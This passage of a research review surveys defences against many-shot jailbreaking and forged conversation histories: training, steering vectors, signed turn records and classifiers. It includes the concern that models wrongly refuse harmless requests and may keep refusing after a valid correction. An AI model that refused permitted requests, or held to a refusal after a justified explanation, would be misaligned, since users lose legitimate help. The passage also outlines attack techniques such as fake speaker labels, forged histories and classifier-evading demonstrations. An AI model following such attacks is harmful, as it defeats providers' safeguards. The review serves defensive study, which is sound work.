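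Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a better result on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks that ended with a proper refusal and ordinary conversations that ended normally. Half of the attacks marked the invented dialogue with made-up speaker labels instead of the model's own turn markers. After training, the probability of a harmful reply rose much more slowly with the number of shots, and on some test sets it stopped rising.

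The retrained model also gave acceptable replies more often. After 48 harmful demonstrations from one test set, it replied acceptably to 98% of requests, compared with 54% or 56%, depending on the judge, for the original model. On a test where the demonstrations showed an assistant insulting its users, the share of acceptable replies rose from 3–4% with the original model to at least 97% with the retrained one.

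Mistaken refusals also fell, which suggests that resisting long attacks need not make a model more cautious in general. Replies in long harmless conversations got slightly worse. Two judge models compared replies side by side and preferred the original model's 52% to 59% of the time and the retrained model's 18% to 23% of the time, apparently because the retrained model explained less. The tests stopped at about 8,000 tokens, far short of the longest attacks, and the demonstrations contained no corrections.

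Ackerman and Panickssery also tested input sanitization, in which the provider strips turn markers from the user's text. This alone stopped nearly all the attacks that used harmful questions, but they suspect that the small model failed to follow the made-up turn labels and that a larger one would follow them. Sanitization also doesn't block text that a developer's software places directly in assistant turns.

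Chen and colleagues' comparison includes two other training methods, both of which use attacks spread over several turns. They reduced PANDAS's success rate on AdvBench from 96% to 41% and 38%. The stronger method, MUSE, raised mistaken refusals on XSTest from 9% to 28%, so the effect of training on mistaken refusals seems to depend heavily on the method.

GPT-OSS-20B may be a released model that had such training. Its compliance stayed low with up to 128 harmful demonstrations, and Dai and Patel conjecture that OpenAI trained it against many-shot attacks. They add that its training may never have included harmless and harmful examples mixed together, which could explain why harmless ones raised its compliance slightly. They had no access to the training data, and other causes are possible, such as the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Meta also trained Llama-3.1-8B for safety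 on long prompts, but that did not make it resistant.

### Changing activations instead of the prompt

A safety instruction works only if the model still attends to it when it writes the reply. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, tested defences that act on every token instead. The simplest is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers v that software adds to the model's activations h:

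h ← h + α · v

The strength α is a setting that the provider chooses. To find v, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and subtracted the average for harmless ones that it answered. A more elaborate version adds nothing unless the activations cross a learned threshold:

h ← h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

The software adds nothing at a token where w · h + b is −0.5, and adds 2α times the vector at a token where it is 2.

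They learned w, b and v by training on about 18,000 synthetic documents in which an AI follows Anthropic's published principles for its models. They trained a second copy on documents about careful work that contained nothing about values, then subtracted its effect to leave mostly the values. None of the documents contained a jailbreak. They also built versions that make a small change to the model's weights.

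The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. To test whether longer prompts weaken a defence, Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between the safety instruction and an attack. On short prompts, the instruction worked about as well as the other methods. With enough padding, the model resisted attacks less often with the instruction than without it. The steering vectors and weight changes kept working.

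The subtracted versions also worked better against attackers who adapt over several turns. They raised the rate of successful defence by about 30 percentage points on average, compared with seven or eight for the simple refusal vector and three to five for the safety instruction. The gains were somewhat smaller and less consistent on three other model families.

The defence raised mistaken refusals by 10 to 18 points and lowered scores on coding and tool use. A provider can lower α to reduce these effects, but this also weakens the protection.

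This result fits the way the reminder faded in the PANDAS tests, but the study that found it didn't test any many-shot attacks. A book about horses only separates the instruction from the request. A hundred harmful answers also give the model a pattern to follow, so a defence that still works after the book could fail against the demonstrations.

Ackerman and Panickssery tried to stop many-shot jailbreaking by steering activations, but every version either had no effect or also disrupted normal use of the prompt. Their vectors represented who was speaking, in the hope that the model would stop treating invented replies as its own. Lowet and Kurzeja's newer vectors represented refusal or good conduct, so the two results do not contradict each other. These results suggest testing the newer vectors on many-shot prompts, but offer little support for defences based on how the model represents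 authorship.

### Records of what the model wrote

A provider can verify who wrote each turn without relying on the model by keeping a record of the conversation. One method uses a hash, a short code computed from a text that changes if even one character is altered. The server stores a hash of the conversation after each turn and recomputes it before the next. If an attacker has inserted a refusal and a complaint, the two hashes will differ. The calculation must include a secret key, or the attacker could alter the history and produce a matching hash.

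Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, tested a check for altered replies, using false facts on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The check caught all 20 conversations in which they had rewritten an earlier reply. It flagged none of the 40 in which the false claim was in the current message, and the model accepted the claim every time. The perfect detection is unsurprising because the same software made the changes and looked for them. Even without a defence, the model accepted false claims in rewritten replies less than 1% of the time, so the check had almost nothing to prevent.

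A larger follow-up, *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026), detected all 126 altered histories on each model with no false alarms. Defences that instead look for suspicious patterns in the text flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions.

A record of the turns the model produced would help against corrected refusals only when the attacker presents the invented turns as real assistant turns. If the attacker writes the whole dialogue inside one message, the record correctly shows that the user sent it. Developers also write assistant turns for legitimate reasons, so a provider that rejected every unrecorded turn would break many honest applications.

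The case for keeping conversation records on a server is clearest on websites, where visitors have no reason to write the assistant's messages. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, examined 17 chatbot plugins used by more than 10,000 sites. Eight of them, on about 8,000 sites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking it. Forging that history, including by adding fake system messages, made attacks three to eight times as effective at getting a chatbot to do things its owner had not intended, such as writing code. Other plugins already kept the history on a server, which prevents visitors from forging it.

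Anthropic now checks some conversation histories that developers send. Its models return their reasoning in encrypted blocks, which developers send back with the next request. Anthropic says that for affected accounts and certain models, the service returns an error if someone has changed the messages before a block. The service accepts the request if the developer removes the blocks, so it would presumably also accept a fabricated history that never had any.

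Such checks can also block honest users. Anthropic's incident report *Elevated errors* (2026) describes a January morning when conversations moved between the company's own service and its cloud partners failed because of invalid signatures. *VCT* (2026) describes a more ambitious design in which the server and the user both sign a linked chain of turns, so that a third party can verify an excerpt without trusting either.

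### Classifiers that read the conversation

A classifier can check for harmful content regardless of who wrote it. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes input guards, which screen a prompt before the model answers, from output guards, which read the request and the reply together and can block the reply.

An input guard should easily detect many-shot prompts, because the demonstrations are themselves harmful text. Chen and colleagues kept only demonstrations whose questions and answers Llama Guard classified as unsafe, so a provider that ran the same classifier on each exchange would have flagged every demonstration. An attacker could use milder demonstrations that escape the classifier, but those might also be less effective.

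An output guard would catch the harmful reply instead. Llama Guard judged the replies in most of the PANDAS experiments, so using it to block replies would by definition have stopped every success it counted. Its usefulness as a defence depends on how many harmful replies it misses. In the sample of 97 that human raters checked, it missed no harmful replies and wrongly flagged five harmless ones, but nobody had written those replies to deceive it.

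A classifier that reads the whole conversation has more evidence, but the earlier turns can also mislead it. Bullwinkel and colleagues' classifier, for example, labelled a smaller share of the same harmful reply as harmful when more of the conversation came before it. A classifier that checks each exchange separately would avoid that problem but would miss requests that are harmful only in context.

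Lowet and Kurzeja say recent classifiers have brought much progress, and they cite work by Anthropic and Google on classifiers for production use. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested such a classifier against PANDAS. These classifiers usually end the exchange when they detect danger, so a false alarm can cut off a user who made a harmless request.

### When the user is right

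Suppose a model trained to withhold recipes wrongly refuses a question about storing pancakes, and the user explains that no recipe is needed. None of these studies measured how a model responds to such a correction. They measured mistaken refusals only on single requests, so the effects below are predictions based on how each defence works.

| Defence | Likely effect on the second reply |
|---|---|
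| Safety reminder | Slightly more caution, fading as the conversation grows |
| Perplexity filter | None, since the explanation is ordinary text |
| Scrambling | May garble the words that explain the mistake |
| Appended refusal | Puts a new refusal between the explanation and the reply |
| Training | Depends on whether the training data included justified corrections |
| Changed activations | More refusals, whatever the user explains |
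| Record of turns | None, since the conversation is genuine |
| Classifier | None, unless it mistakes the topic or the persistence for an attack |

The appended refusal is the most worrying entry. It works because the model gives so much weight to the last example, but here that example would follow a user's valid explanation, so the model might wrongly refuse again. Rates of mistaken refusal on XSTest were low, which is somewhat reassuring, but in those tests the model had not just refused.

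Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that a provider could strengthen their method during a session that shows persistent abuse. If a monitor counted complaints about refusals as a sign of abuse, the stronger setting would also apply to users who complained because a harmless request was refused. The monitor would need to judge the request itself, as the feedback model in *The Alignment Waltz* learned to do.

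A record of turns separates a real complaint from an invented one without making the model stricter, but it cannot show whether the complaint is justified.

Researchers could test these defences by collecting a model's own mistaken refusals, replying to each with a true explanation, and counting how many the model reverses with and without each defence. They would also need a matching set of proper refusals, each followed by a bare complaint, to check that the model still refuses. If a defence preserved the proper refusals but also stopped the model from correcting the mistaken ones, it would only have made the model less likely to reverse any refusal.
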